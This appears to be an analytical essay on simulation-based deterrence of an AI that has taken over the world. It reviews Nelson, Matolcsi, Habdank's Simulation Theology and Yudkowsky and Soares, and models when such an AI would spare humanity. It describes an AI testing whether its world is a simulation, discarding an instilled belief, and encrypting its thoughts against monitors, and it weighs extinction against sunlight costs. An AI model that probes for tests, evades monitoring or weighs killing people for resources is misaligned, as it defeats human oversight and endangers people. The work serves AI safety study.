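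These signs are strong evidence against a simulation run by one of today's laboratories. A laboratory couldn't give the AI a planet's worth of computing power, and it doesn't have a billion simulated traders. It could instead try to alter the AI's mind so that it falsely remembered factoring the number. But a suspicious AI could use the factors elsewhere, for instance as the key to encrypt its notes, and false factors would then cause errors that the laboratory would have to find and hide. The laboratory would have to keep doing this as the AI became more intelligent. Developers who understood an AI's thoughts that well could probably build one they didn't need to fool.

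An AI would need time and freedom to run such checks. *Alignment by default* suggests that it might also decline to run them if it feared that simulators would punish it for looking. But an AI that has taken over the world will have seen most of these signs without looking for them.

### Simulators far more advanced than people

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superintelligence might "worry a little" about a larger simulation run by beings outside the universe. The signs above can't rule this out, because a simulation of the whole universe would contain the AI's origins, plenty of computing power, and simulated people who really do make the trades.

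Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, but the simulators he has in mind are our distant descendants, and they only have to fool a young AI. Such an AI would find it hard to argue that simulating its world would take too much computing power, because it doesn't know what computers exist outside that world, or even whether the same physics applies there. The simulators could also interfere with its sensors and its thinking. Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that nobody was doing this.

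The simplicity of physics might still count against such simulators. A theory that describes both the universe and a larger world that simulates it is longer than a theory that describes the universe alone. If the AI halves its credence for every extra bit in a theory, as Nelson's dangerous AI does, 30 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a billion. One in a billion is still about twice the 4.5 parts in 10 billion that the AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. With 32 extra bits, the credence would be too low to justify that loss. But the penalty may be much smaller if the simulators live under the same physics, because the theory then needs no new laws, only the AI's location in the universe.

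A better reply from Matolcsi's critics is that the AI could ask whether the real world would produce an AI like it, with a history like the one it sees. Soares had already pointed out that simulators would run many histories that never happened. Suppose they choose at random from a million plausible histories, only one of which really happened. An AI that could identify the real history would be a million times more likely to see it in base reality than in any one simulation. If the AI started with even odds of being simulated, seeing the real history would lower its credence to about one in a million.

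A million possible histories would still leave the AI in doubt, because one in a million is far above the sunlight figure. But history could have gone in vastly more than a million ways. A commenter called dxu gave a technical version of this argument under Matolcsi's post, and Soares agreed that it makes a superintelligence hard to fool, even for another superintelligence. Soares added that simulators could solve the problem by using real aliens who were about to build an AI, as he had already conceded to Matolcsi.

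The argument assumes that the AI can tell real histories from invented ones, but Matolcsi doubts that a young AI could. The simulators would have discarded any history that looked false to them, and if they used real planets, the AI would find nothing artificial in its past. If all the histories look equally plausible to the AI, seeing one of them gives it no evidence about whether it is in a simulation.

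The critics are probably right that a mature superintelligence could tell that its world is real, but Matolcsi is probably right that an AI that has only just become able to take over could not. His scheme therefore depends on the AI making a binding commitment before it is able to tell.

### Simulation Theology

Habdank's Simulation Theology, first published as a preprint in February 2026, attempts to give an AI the belief that it is being simulated without deceiving it. In the current version, Habdank bases the details on how engineers train robots. Thousands of simulated robots practise at once, and the engineers use their combined experience to train one neural network, which they then install in a physical robot. In Simulation Theology, humanity is the network in training, and each human life is one practice run. The "Higher-Level Optimizer" that runs our universe will eventually move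 the trained network to base reality, to work there without supervision.

In the robot training Habdank has in mind, the network learns only from its own actions. The actions of an AI that people build inside the simulation therefore provide no usable data, so the AI can't take over people's role. If the AI controlled people or made their lives all alike, it would also spoil the data they provide. If the Optimizer ended the run because people had died out, the AI would end too, since the Optimizer has no reason to extract it.

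Habdank wants this worldview to give an AI three reasons to protect people: humanity is the purpose of the world, the AI's own existence depends on that purpose, and the Optimizer sees everything the AI does. But the Optimizer doesn't know how the run will turn out, and nobody inside the run can know in detail what the Optimizer wants. An AI therefore can't claim the Optimizer's authority for anything, including harming people now to improve them later or refusing to be shut down.

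According to Habdank, the deterrent depends on how strongly the AI believes the worldview, because the threatened punishments would happen only if the worldview were true. His rule compares the gain from a harmful plan with the expected loss, p × q × L, where p is the AI's credence in the worldview, q is the probability it assigns to the plan provoking the Optimizer, and L is the value it places on the run continuing. Halving p therefore halves the expected loss. If the gain is 1, q is 0.5 and L is 1,000, the AI should abandon the plan when p is above 0.002.

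Habdank argues that the AI can't reliably estimate q, because it doesn't know how much harm the Optimizer tolerates, and that it should therefore do no harm, to be safe. But an AI that doesn't know q has no particular reason to think it is high. By Habdank's own account, human history contains much harm that did not end the run, so an AI might infer that the Optimizer tolerates a lot. His argument is stronger when the plan is to kill everyone. That would stop the data completely, so q would be close to 1 if the worldview were true, and the AI's decision would depend mainly on p and L.

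The current version, which cites web pages that Habdank consulted in October 2026, contains no experimental results, and he writes that no model has yet received training in Simulation Theology. He proposes an experiment that compares nine versions of one model. One version has no further training, and one is trained on the full worldview. The other seven receive the same amount of training on different material:

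- ordinary safety training
- an all-seeing observer who does nothing
- a threat of shutdown without an all-seeing observer
- the idea that the AI's survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation
- a plain statement that human flourishing matters
- an equally elaborate cosmology that has nothing to do with good behaviour
- the worldview's rules without the worldview

The experimenters would measure deception and harmful actions when each model thinks someone is watching and when it thinks nobody is. To test the claim about deterrence directly, they would also raise and lower the trained model's credence in the worldview and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. If the rules alone worked as well as the full worldview, Habdank would prefer the rules. Researchers could run a first version now by putting each text into a model's system prompt, the instructions it reads before a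 conversation. He considers this weaker evidence, because a model might ignore the prompt or merely play along.

### Whether an instilled belief would last

Even a successful experiment on present models would not show that a far more intelligent AI would keep the belief. Habdank lists the risks that new evidence or further thought could weaken the belief and that the AI might conclude its designers had deceived it. His main safeguard is to make the worldview consistent with itself and with everything anyone has observed, so that nothing the AI knows can refute it.

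Many incompatible worldviews would meet the same standard. In one, the Optimizer is training AIs, and humanity exists only to build them. An AI that compared this worldview with Habdank's would want a reason to prefer Habdank's, and its developers' having taught it his would not be one. Under Bayes' rule, being told something is evidence for it only if the teller would have been less likely to say it if it were false. Habdank openly chose humanity as the purpose of the world because believing this would make an AI safer, and developers who followed him would teach it whether or not it was true. A reflective AI should therefore return to roughly the credence it would have had without the training.

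The training might still be useful because it would make the AI consider whether it is being simulated. Nelson worried, among other things, that an AI might destroy the world before the simulation hypothesis occurred to it. If the AI would lose as little by sparing humanity as the sunlight figure suggests, even a very low credence in the hypothesis might then be enough to deter it, provided it didn't consider simulators with the opposite wishes just as likely.

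Nested training has a similar limit. An AI that has been through nine simulations has learned that its makers build simulations of a certain quality. If its tenth world is far larger and more detailed than they could build, the first nine give it little reason to think that its makers built the tenth. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI's experience would be little evidence about whether more advanced beings are simulating the whole universe. It might make such beings slightly more plausible, by showing that some intelligent creatures like to simulate AIs, but the AI could have learned that by reading about its own training.

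Developers could try to make the belief immune to evidence. Such a belief would be hard to maintain in an AI that improves itself, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. The AI might correct the belief as an error, or leave it out of the successors it builds.

### What it costs to deceive an AI

If developers taught an AI a false worldview as fact, the AI would repeat it to anyone who asked. Habdank therefore sets four conditions. The worldview must not contradict anything people know, developers must present it to the AI as a constructed hypothesis, the AI must be open about it with users, and the text must be public. Meeting these conditions will probably lower the AI's credence in the worldview and so weaken the deterrent. Habdank thinks the deterrent could still work because his rule doesn't require certainty. His experiment would measure how much the deterrent was weakened.

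Nested training can't meet the same standard, because it aims to make the AI doubt something its developers know to be true. If they also altered the AI's memories to hide the differences between worlds, it would have reason to distrust its memories in the real world only if it knew that they did such things. That knowledge would also give it good reason to protect its mind from them, perhaps by encrypting its thoughts, which would make it harder for them to monitor it for other kinds of bad behaviour.

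Interfering with an AI's mind could also make it harder to bargain with. Soares says that preventing it from checking whether its world is real puts "significant strain" on the possibility of trade. If the AI knew that simulators might be editing its thoughts, it would have reason to distrust its own conclusion that their offer was good. Another participant, habryka, thought that trying to fool a young superintelligence would probably lead to retaliation by mature ones.

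Matolcsi answered that he wasn't trying to fool anyone, because his offer is good for the AI by its own standards. An AI in base reality would get nothing for sparing people under either his scheme or nested training. But under his scheme, simulated AIs that spared people would receive their planets, so the AI in base reality would have taken a fair bet and lost. With nested training, there may be no such reward anywhere, and the AI could later find out that its makers had cheated it.

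## What simulators would reward

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation has a reason to spare humanity if it expects the simulators to reward that, but it has a reason to kill everyone if it expects them to reward putting the Earth to better use. The suspicion therefore deters the AI only if it thinks simulators who would reward sparing people are more likely than simulators who would reward killing them. According to the symmetry objection, nothing the AI observes gives it grounds to think this.

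### The objection

The fullest version of the objection comes from a commenter on *Alignment by default*. The post's author thought that an AI would suspect a test of its willingness to spare its creators. The commenter asked why it would suspect that rather than a test of how efficiently it used every atom of their bodies. The author answered that the creators would run the test because they want to live. But this assumes that the people inside the simulation want the same things as whoever is running it. The commenter replied that, for all the AI knows, another AI built the simulation to measure its abilities.

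If the AI thought that its world must be either real or a test of mercy, even a tiny credence in the test might deter it. The commenter added that simulators might instead want to know whether the AI is willing to kill its creators, how well it designs a Dyson shell, how faithfully it pursues its own goal, or how well it does any of countless other things that are easier without people around. Even if mercy were the most likely single purpose, it could still be less likely than all the others combined.

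The author responded by listing tests that an AI could pass without killing anyone, such as reaching its goals unnoticed, trading with its creators, or doing nothing. The commenter pointed out that an AI could trade with people first and kill them afterwards, and that human survival is a very specific outcome that few tests would require. The author replied that people can't trade once they are dead, and that their survival is easy to arrange for an AI that wants it.

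The lists don't settle the matter, because either side could extend its list indefinitely. Many of the entries also belong on neither list. If an AI could pass a test of trading regardless of whether it later killed people, it would have no reason to consider that test when deciding whether to kill them. Simulators who run such tests therefore belong under r in the decision rule, with base reality.

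Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They see no particular reason for simulators beyond the universe to care how an AI treats people. They say the same about older superintelligences elsewhere in this universe, though some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought these might distrust an AI that had killed its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to deal with one another for benefits that each can verify, not out of honour. They think humans aren't clever enough to make such deals, so killing them wouldn't make an AI look like a traitor to other superintelligences.

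They acknowledge that an AI might see some tiny risk in killing people. But it would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of using Earth's resources early in its expansion, and against equally remote possibilities, such as an alien who would for some reason be very upset if the AI *didn't* kill the humans.

Only the upset alien would offset a simulator who rewards mercy. Indifferent simulators would not, however numerous they are. If 999 in every thousand simulators are indifferent and the remaining one rewards mercy, an AI that loses only a little sunlight by sparing people still has good reason to spare them. To show that deterrence fails when the AI would lose so little, a critic has to establish that the AI should take the upset alien, or something like it, about as seriously as the merciful simulator.

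### Many gods

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the idea of deterrence to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because belief requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who punishes Christians and one who rewards people who refuse to believe without evidence. Someone who considers all of them no longer has a clear reason to believe in Pascal's God.

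The objection is harder to answer in Pascal's case than in the AI's, because Pascal's stakes are infinite. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a god a thousand times likelier than its rival is no better a bet. If one god offers infinite bliss and another threatens infinite torment for the same act, the expected value of that act is undefined. As long as the AI's possible rewards and punishments are finite, it can subtract the expected punishments from the expected rewards, and the likelier simulator counts for more.

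Defenders of the wager sometimes answer that a god whom people have worshipped for centuries deserves more credence than one a philosopher has just invented. An AI might similarly give more credence to simulators who have an intelligible reason to run a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares chose their example of the upset alien partly because it has no such reason. But this reply supports deterrence only if intelligible simulators would also favour mercy.

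### How large the bias must be

Suppose that G and K are both 1, so that the AI can gain as much from simulators who reward sparing as it can lose to simulators who penalise it. The decision rule then becomes

s − k > r × c

If s and k are both one in a million, or both one in ten, the left side is zero, and the AI would destroy humanity if it stood to lose anything at all by sparing people.

Suppose s is 0.1 per cent larger than k, so that s is 1.001 in a million and k is one in a million. The difference is one in a billion, more than twice the 4.5 parts in 10 billion that the AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight, so the AI spares humanity. Any bias above 0.045 per cent would have been enough.

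A bias in the other direction does as much harm. Suppose an AI cares about people just enough to give up a billionth of its resources to keep them alive. If it never thought about simulators, it would let them have their sunlight, which is 0.45 billionths of its resources. If it does think about simulators, and k is larger than s by 0.1 per cent, sparing people means giving up another billionth, for a total of 1.45 billionths, so it kills them.

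With a cost of one in a thousand, as in Nelson's example, credences of around one in a million are useless. Even if k is zero, s is a thousand times too small. The AI needs a much higher credence in simulators who care one way or the other. Let t be that total, s + k. The share of it that must belong to simulators who reward sparing is

s / t > 1/2 + (1 − t) × c / 2t

The table gives this share for both costs.

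| Total credence in simulators who care (t) | Share needed if c is 4.5 in 10 billion | Share needed if c is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 50.01% | No share is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.00002% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.000002% | 54.95% |
| 1 in 3 | 50.00000005% | 50.1% |

If an AI would lose only some sunlight by sparing people, almost any bias towards mercy is enough. An AI in a race with rivals might lose far more, so the size of the bias matters too. Habdank's Simulation Theology is an attempt to instil a large bias by teaching the AI that its simulator wants humanity to flourish. The other replies to the symmetry objection are arguments that the AI would have such a bias without being taught this.

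### Tests that penalise mercy only slightly

The revised argument in *Alignment by default* is that a test of mercy is a plausible reason to simulate an AI, while hardly any simulator would want humanity dead for its own sake. In nearly every other test, human extinction would be an unintended by-product of doing something else well. The AI would lose very little by avoiding it, so it might as well spare humanity in case it is being tested for mercy.

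This reply changes K, not k. Suppose the simulators want the best possible Dyson shell and reward the AI in proportion to the energy it collects. An AI that leaves a hole for Earth loses 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its reward, the same fraction it would lose in base reality. Suppose also that the AI thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of simulators like these, and only a one in a million chance of simulators who would leave it with nothing if it killed people. As a fraction of the full reward, sparing people then lowers its expected reward by 4.5 × 10⁻¹² because of the first group and raises it by 10⁻⁶ because of the second, over 200,000 times as much.

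The commenter's alternatives therefore weaken the case for deterrence much less than they first appear to. The AI can treat most tests of efficiency as though they were base reality, and the only simulators who can balance those who reward it for sparing people are those who would penalize it for sparing them by taking away a large part of its reward.

The commenter imagined two such simulators. In one case, a more powerful AI wants to find the best way to get rid of humanity. It runs many subordinate AIs in simulations and lets the best performer carry out its plan in reality. In the other, the simulation is a trial for a video game character, and the developers install the winner on many computers. In both cases a close second gets nothing, so a slight loss of efficiency could deprive the AI of the whole reward.

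### When only the best performer wins

How much a small handicap matters in a contest depends on how close the contest is. Suppose that N AIs compete, and that differences in skill and luck spread their scores evenly over a range of width w. One of them spares people and so scores δ less than it otherwise would. If none of its rivals spares anyone, its chance of winning falls from 1/N to

(1/N) × (1 − δ/w)ᴺ

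With a thousand contestants and a range of one per cent, a handicap of 4.5 parts in 10 billion lowers the AI's chance of winning by less than one part in 20,000 of its original value. The AI would lose most of that chance only if there were more than about 15 million contestants, or if they were almost exactly equal.

Speed would be a more dangerous thing to score. Christiano guessed that sparing people might delay an AI's expansion by about a month. If the contestants' finishing times are spread over five years, a month is a sixtieth of the range. An AI that spared people would then lose about four-fifths of its chance in a contest of a hundred, and virtually all of it in a contest of a thousand. (If all the contestants reasoned alike and spared people, none would fall behind, but a few ruthless ones could spoil this.)

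An AI has as much to lose if simulators run a contest among a thousand AIs as if they run a single trial, because two effects cancel out. Each AI in the contest has only a one in a thousand chance of winning. But the contest contains a thousand simulated AIs, so an AI that counts the places where it might be should consider itself a thousand times likelier to be in a contest of that size than in a single trial.

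Contests of this kind could therefore outweigh tests of mercy, but only if simulators often run them and score something that depends on people's deaths. The story about getting rid of humanity gives little reason to expect that. An AI that has yet to get rid of humanity is probably young, and if it could already simulate whole planets convincingly, it would have little need for help with its plan. An AI spreading through space might run such contests to prepare for civilisations it had not yet met, but it would probably be so much more powerful than them that it would not need to choose a plan because it was a month faster.

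The video game is more troubling because its developers might reward anything. They might reward a ruthless villain or one that players can bargain with, and the story gives the AI no reason to expect one more than the other.

### Who would simulate the arrival of AI

David Matolcsi, who proposes rewarding simulated AIs for sparing people, thinks an AI could make a good guess about who might be simulating it. If the AI were on the verge of taking over the Earth, obvious candidates would be the descendants of people who lived through it. In his view, they would have at least as good a reason to simulate that moment as an unaligned AI would. He concludes that the AI's credence that its simulators, if it has any, are friendly to humans should be at least as high as its credence that humanity, and not an AI, would end up controlling the universe. Public promises to reward mercy would raise its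 credence in friendly simulators further, by giving people's descendants another reason to run such simulations.

Many pessimists about AI think that humanity's chance of ending up in control is small. But unaligned AIs could outnumber friendly civilisations without cancelling their influence, because only some of the unaligned AIs would run simulations that penalise mercy. Suppose that friendly civilisations win in a fraction q of worlds and reward mercy in all their simulations. Unaligned AIs win in the rest, run equally many simulations per world, and penalise mercy in a fraction f of them. If the stakes are equal, s is larger than k when

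q > (1 − q) × f

If q is 1 per cent, f must be below about 1.01 per cent. If friendly civilisations ran ten times as many simulations, because they had promised to or cared more, f could be as high as 10.1 per cent. The dispute is then about what unaligned AIs would use simulations for.

*Our Reality* offers the most detailed suggestion, in which an unaligned AI studies its future rivals. It would start from evolved life because evolution can produce a much smaller range of minds than the range of possible superintelligences. It would simulate reckless species more often than sensible ones, because there are many more kinds of unaligned AI than aligned AI and it needs a large enough sample of each. It would also concentrate on species that appear early in the universe's history, since their AIs would have had time to occupy more space.

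Such an AI would have a reason not to reward or penalise mercy, because a rival that behaved unusually in the hope of a reward would make the simulator's data worse. The post also predicts that these simulations end soon after humans lose control. A simulated superintelligence might be dangerous, and other superintelligences might regard simulating one as a hostile act. An AI that had taken over the Earth and was still running would therefore have evidence that it wasn't in this sort of simulation.

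The post lists several reasons why its thesis might be wrong. Superintelligences might be able to predict one another without simulations, or might find a more efficient way to estimate which rivals exist. They might also be so far apart that they never expect to meet. One commenter pointed out that an aligned AI would also need to know about its rivals, so the simulator needn't be a paperclip maximiser. None of this gives the AI much reason to expect that it would be penalised for sparing humanity.

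A commenter on *Alignment by default* suggested that the victorious AI might create many simulated Earths and reward the AIs on them that use the planet most efficiently. The post's author asked, "What for?" Perhaps it wants its younger self to feel free to destroy humanity. It would gain at most c from this, since that is all its younger self would otherwise have given up, so it would spend no more than c on the rewards.

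People might offer more. Suppose they control one world in a hundred and devote one part in ten million of their resources to rewarding mercy, the fraction Matolcsi thinks they could give. Averaged over all worlds, their offer is one part in a billion. Victorious AIs control the other 99 worlds, and if c is the sunlight figure, they would offer at most about 4.5 parts in 10 billion for destruction. The young AI would also lose roughly the same amount in sunlight by sparing humanity, which brings the total to about nine parts in 10 billion, slightly less than the reward for mercy. If c were one part in 100 million, Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, the AIs could offer about ten times as much as people. The outcome again depends on the young AI losing very little by sparing humanity.

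### The purposes simulations might have

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, tried to work out what kind of simulation humanity is most likely to be in, if it is in one. They listed the purposes an advanced civilisation might have for detailed simulations and, for some purposes, estimated how many simulations it would need. They assumed that the probability of being in a given kind of simulation is proportional to how many of that kind simulators run.

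The table below lists their main purposes. The last column is an inference from each purpose, because the typology covers the risk that simulators will switch humanity off, not how they would treat an AI.

| Purpose | Number of simulations suggested | Likely attitude to an AI that spares people |
|---|---|---|
| Confining a first AI in a virtual world to study its safety | Tens to thousands | Favourable, if the AI is also obedient |
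| Making AIs unsure whether they are simulated, so that they don't harm people | Perhaps trillions | Favourable |
| A confined AI simulating its owners in order to blackmail them | Tens to thousands | None, because the owners are the target |
| Producing training data for a new AI | Probably few | None |
| Studying how civilisations die out, or what AIs they create | Not stated, but likely to be common | None, because a reward might distort the results |
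| Bringing dead people back by replaying history | Perhaps one | Mildly favourable |
| Entertainment | Not stated | Unclear |
| Increasing the share of happy observers in the universe | Not stated | Probably favourable |

None of the eight purposes on the list is to kill people. Four give simulators at least some reason to favour mercy, three give them no reason to care, and entertainment could give them a reason for or against it. If the list is even roughly complete, it supports the reply that few simulators would want extinction for its own sake, and it gives the AI some reason to lean towards sparing humanity.

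The largest number on the list, trillions, is how many simulations Turchin and colleagues think it might take to make every possible dangerous AI doubt its reality, as Nelson proposed. It isn't a forecast that anyone will run them. An AI that doubts that people's descendants would carry out Nelson's plan should reduce the number, perhaps to zero. The list may also leave out important purposes. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* includes simulations that people run for economic purposes, to manipulate or threaten others, or out of malice. Malicious simulators might well enjoy watching humanity die, and they would count towards k.

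Turchin and colleagues also doubt that the simulators would be human. Bostrom's argument concerns civilisations that simulate their own ancestors, but a universe with many civilisations could contain far more simulations run by aliens. Aliens might simulate humanity for entertainment, as people put dragons in computer games, or to study how often civilisations like ours survive. Perhaps Earth never existed in base reality, and an alien intelligence is trying out different starting conditions for evolution.

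Matolcsi's argument is weaker if the simulators are aliens, because aliens have no ancestors on Earth to feel loyal to. But aliens who had once feared their own AI might want AIs in general to spare their makers. They could simulate AIs that threatened humans or any other species in the same position. Alien simulators are more likely than human ones to be indifferent, but there is no clear reason why they would be hostile.

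### Evidence about the simulators' character

The AI could also look for evidence of its simulators' character in the world they made. Turchin and colleagues point out that a benevolent superintelligence would probably not recreate a past in which children die of cancer. So much suffering is therefore evidence that whoever runs the simulation is indifferent or cruel. *Our Reality* uses the same observation as evidence that a paperclip maximiser runs it.

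Suppose that simulators who would reward mercy are a hundred times less likely than other simulators to create a world like this one. If an AI started with s at one in a million, seeing the world's suffering would reduce s to about one in 100 million. That is still more than enough to protect the sunlight if k is zero or very small. But if k also started at one in a million, and the simulators who penalise mercy don't object to suffering, k would now be a hundred times larger than s.

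Suffering is weaker evidence of the simulators' cruelty for an AI than for a person. A person in pain knows that the pain is real, but an AI sees only people's behaviour, and the simulators might have arranged for nobody to feel the worst pain. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent simulator could switch off people's experiences during intense pain and leave them with faint false memories of it. An AI that knew of this possibility would still have to consider how many simulators would take the trouble.

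Entertainment is another possible purpose that looks different to an AI. *Alignment by default* calls it unlikely, while the commenter thought it might account for most of the realistic simulations humans make. Turchin and colleagues note that films, games and books already make up most of the simulations people create, but they think most human lives are too boring to make a good game. *Our Reality* adds that players usually choose to be kings rather than peasants, and that history has no satisfying plot.

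An AI about to take over a planet can't reassure itself in this way, because its position is the sort a player would choose. *Our Reality* exempts leading AI models from its argument, if they are conscious. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Turchin and colleagues quote, advised people who might be in a simulation to be entertaining and to take part in important events. It is hard to say what this advice implies for the AI, because an audience might enjoy watching humanity go extinct but would then lose most of the characters it was watching.

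### Acting without knowing what simulators want

These considerations seem to favour mercy slightly, because several kinds of simulator have a reason to reward it and few have a reason to penalise it heavily. But they rest on guesses about civilisations that nobody has observed. Matolcsi admits that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it became radically uncertain what they wanted. He finds this unlikely, because he doubts that many other explanations of the simulation would be as probable as a successful humanity running it. Nelson was more worried, writing in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* that other simulation arguments might completely overwhelm the one for deterrence and leave people unable to predict or influence what the AI did.

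An AI with no idea what simulators want might decide that s and k are equal, and so ignore the simulators and do what it would have done in base reality. Critics draw this conclusion from the symmetry objection, but having no reason to think one quantity is larger than another is different from having reason to think they are equal. Most people have no idea whether Peru or Congo has more beetles, but few would bet that the numbers are within 0.045 per cent of each other. In the earlier example, if s is larger than k, the two would have to be at least that close for the AI's own loss of sunlight to determine its choice.

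An AI that forms its best estimates of s and k, however poor they are, will therefore almost certainly find one larger than the other. If it maximises expected value, it will act on the difference. People who can't predict its estimates might reasonably think it about as likely to favour mercy as killing. *Alignment by default* reaches a similar conclusion. Even odds would be good news only for people who had expected an AI to kill everyone, and would be much worse than expected for anyone who thought it would spare people out of slight kindness.

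The AI might instead refuse to act on a difference between s and k that it regards as an accident of its guesses. It could do this by adopting Weatherson's view that some uncertainty is best represented by a range of probabilities. Suppose the AI can say only that s and k each lie between zero and one in ten million. Sparing people is better for some values in these ranges, and killing them is better for others. A cautious AI might compare the worst that could happen under each choice. The most it could lose to simulators is the same either way, so only the sunlight differs, and the AI kills everyone to get it. Under this rule the symmetry objection succeeds even though the AI doesn't believe that s and k are equal.

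A patient AI might do better to put off the decision, since it can't undo an extinction. Suppose it thinks that s and k differ by one in ten million, that either could be the larger, and that it could eventually find out which. Learning the answer is worth about one part in 20 million to it, because half the time it would discover that it should spare people. At Ord's rate of one part in 60 billion a month, it could wait about 250 years before the delay lost more than the answer was worth. But it may never learn the answer if the simulators give no sign of what they want.

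### Whether the objection proves too much

*Alignment by default* argues that the symmetry objection "proves too much", because the same reasoning would lead to conclusions nobody accepts. If an AI that suspected it had a creator could infer nothing about what the creator wanted, then people who knew that God made the world could infer nothing about the purpose of life. Yet people care much more about whether God exists than about whether dragons do, presumably because they think God's existence would affect how they ought to live.

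The commenter answered that someone who knew a specific being had created them could use what they knew about it to work out its wishes, but that suspecting you are in a simulation makes you less sure who created you. An AI might have been confident that humans made it, but if it is in a simulation, those humans are part of the simulation, and its real creator could be anyone.

The author replied that simulations are less useful the more they differ from reality, so the real creators probably resemble the simulated ones. That may be so if the simulators want to learn about themselves or their ancestors. But people also simulate things that are quite unlike them and that they don't want to succeed. A meteorologist who models a hurricane accurately doesn't necessarily want it to reach land. Similarly, the AI could infer from an accurate simulation of humans that somebody is interested in humans,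 but not that they want humans to survive.

One could also plausibly conclude that merely suspecting one is in a simulation should not change one's behavior. Nelson's list includes the observation that humans never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and he feared the same might be true of other intelligences. If the objection is right, people who ignore these arguments are behaving sensibly.

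The author had the same worry about the revised argument for mercy, which seemed to prove too much because it would make almost any powerful AI safe. The argument also seems to apply to much more than people. If an AI should spare humanity in case somebody is testing for that, perhaps it should also spare whales and leave Jupiter alone. At 4.5 parts in 10 billion each, an AI could make a million such concessions with less than 0.05% of its resources. But concessions can conflict. A simulator might want Jupiter left alone or might want it turned into something useful, and the AI would need a reason to expect the first more than the second. The case for sparing humanity is stronger, because humanity might have descendants who run simulations.

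The objection does not apply to tests run by the AI's own developers. An AI that suspects they are testing it in a staged environment has plenty of evidence about what they want. They trained it, may have penalised it for harmful behaviour, and have probably published documents explaining how they hope it will act. It would be unreasonable for the AI to think them as likely to want a massacre as restraint, so its s is far larger than its k. The AI can no longer rely on this evidence once it has taken over the world and stopped believing that its developers could be behind what it sees.

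## Which goals and ways of deciding leave an AI open to deterrence

Whether an AI that suspects it is in a simulation will spare people also depends on what it wants and how it decides. Two AIs could agree on every credence in the decision rule and still treat humanity differently. One might want more than any simulator could give it, while the other would settle for very little, or one might give in to a threat that the other had resolved to ignore.

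### The same credence with two goals

A paperclip maximiser has a linear goal and values each extra planet as much as the last, while an AI with a satiable goal needs only limited resources. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) considers how each would respond to believing it is in a simulation. An AI that believes this has a reason to do what the simulators want, because they could switch it off and it couldn't stop them. But an AI with a linear goal may think it is quite likely to be in a simulation and still act as if its world were real, because it could achieve so much more in a real world. An AI whose satisfaction approaches an upper limit could get more of what it wants within the simulation, so it has more reason to cooperate.

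Some illustrative figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose an AI that has taken over could use a trillion planets in base reality, and that sparing humanity would cost it 1,000 of them, mostly through delay. If it is in a simulation, the simulators will give it ten real planets for sparing people and nothing for killing them. It gives no credence to simulators who penalise mercy. An AI with a linear goal simply counts planets. An AI with a satiable goal might value n planets at

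U(n) = n / (n + 1)

One planet then gives the AI half of its maximum satisfaction of 1, and ten planets give it 91 per cent.

| Goal | Credence in the simulation | Expected gain from sparing | Expected loss from sparing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 1 planet | 900 planets | Destroys humanity |
| Linear | 99% | 9.9 planets | 10 planets | Destroys humanity |
| Satiable | 10% | 0.091 | about 10⁻²¹ | Spares humanity |

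The linear AI destroys humanity even when it is 99 per cent sure that a watcher would reward it for sparing people. The satiable AI would spare people even if it put the chance of such a watcher at little more than one in 10²¹, because giving up a thousand planets out of a trillion makes almost no difference to it.

An AI with a linear goal can still be influenced, but only by a large reward. If it gave a 10 per cent chance to being in a simulation, simulators would have to offer it more than 9,000 planets. Matolcsi's threshold of one in 11 is much easier to meet because it assumes that sparing people means giving up only one planet.

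The gap between the two AIs widens if people ask for more than being spared. Suppose the simulators want the AI to keep only ten planets and hand over everything else, and will again give it ten if it agrees. If the satiable AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is being simulated, it expects to gain 0.091 and lose 0.082, so it accepts. The linear AI would want about nine trillion planets in return, nine times as many as it could take in base reality.

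A satiable AI worries much more about ending up with nothing. If people left alive had a one in a million chance of building a rival that took everything from it, that risk would matter far more to it than the 1,000 planets, and the credence in being simulated needed to deter it would rise from about 10⁻²¹ to about 10⁻⁶. It would be just as sensitive to simulators who penalise mercy as to those who reward it. A satiable goal therefore makes an AI easier to influence, whatever the simulator wants.

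In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi compares the linear AI's reasoning to an inverted Pascal's wager, in which God almost certainly exists, but so much more is at stake if He doesn't that one should act as though He didn't. He doubts that more is at stake if the AI is not in a simulation, because the simulators' universe might be so much larger than the one the AI can see that a tiny slice of it would be worth more than everything in the AI's. He suggests that people could put some of their simulated Earths in universes much smaller than ours. An AI that knew they did this would have reason to suspect that its own universe was a small one too.

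Very large stakes can also work against deterrence. In a comment on *Things that could go wrong* (2007), the first version of Nelson's list of possible failures, Michael Vassar pointed out that an AI might see a small probability of an infinite payoff if its world is real. That chance would outweigh any finite reward from simulators. A chance of an infinite payoff in some other, less likely kind of simulation would outweigh it too. An AI whose satisfaction has an upper limit avoids both problems, since nothing can be worth infinitely much to it.

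Developers may have some choice in the matter. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that additional resources matter less and less to them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Its main example is an AI that values w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe if it rebels, and a 51 per cent chance of being paid what people promise if it cooperates. Rebellion is worth 0.5 to it, and cooperation for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

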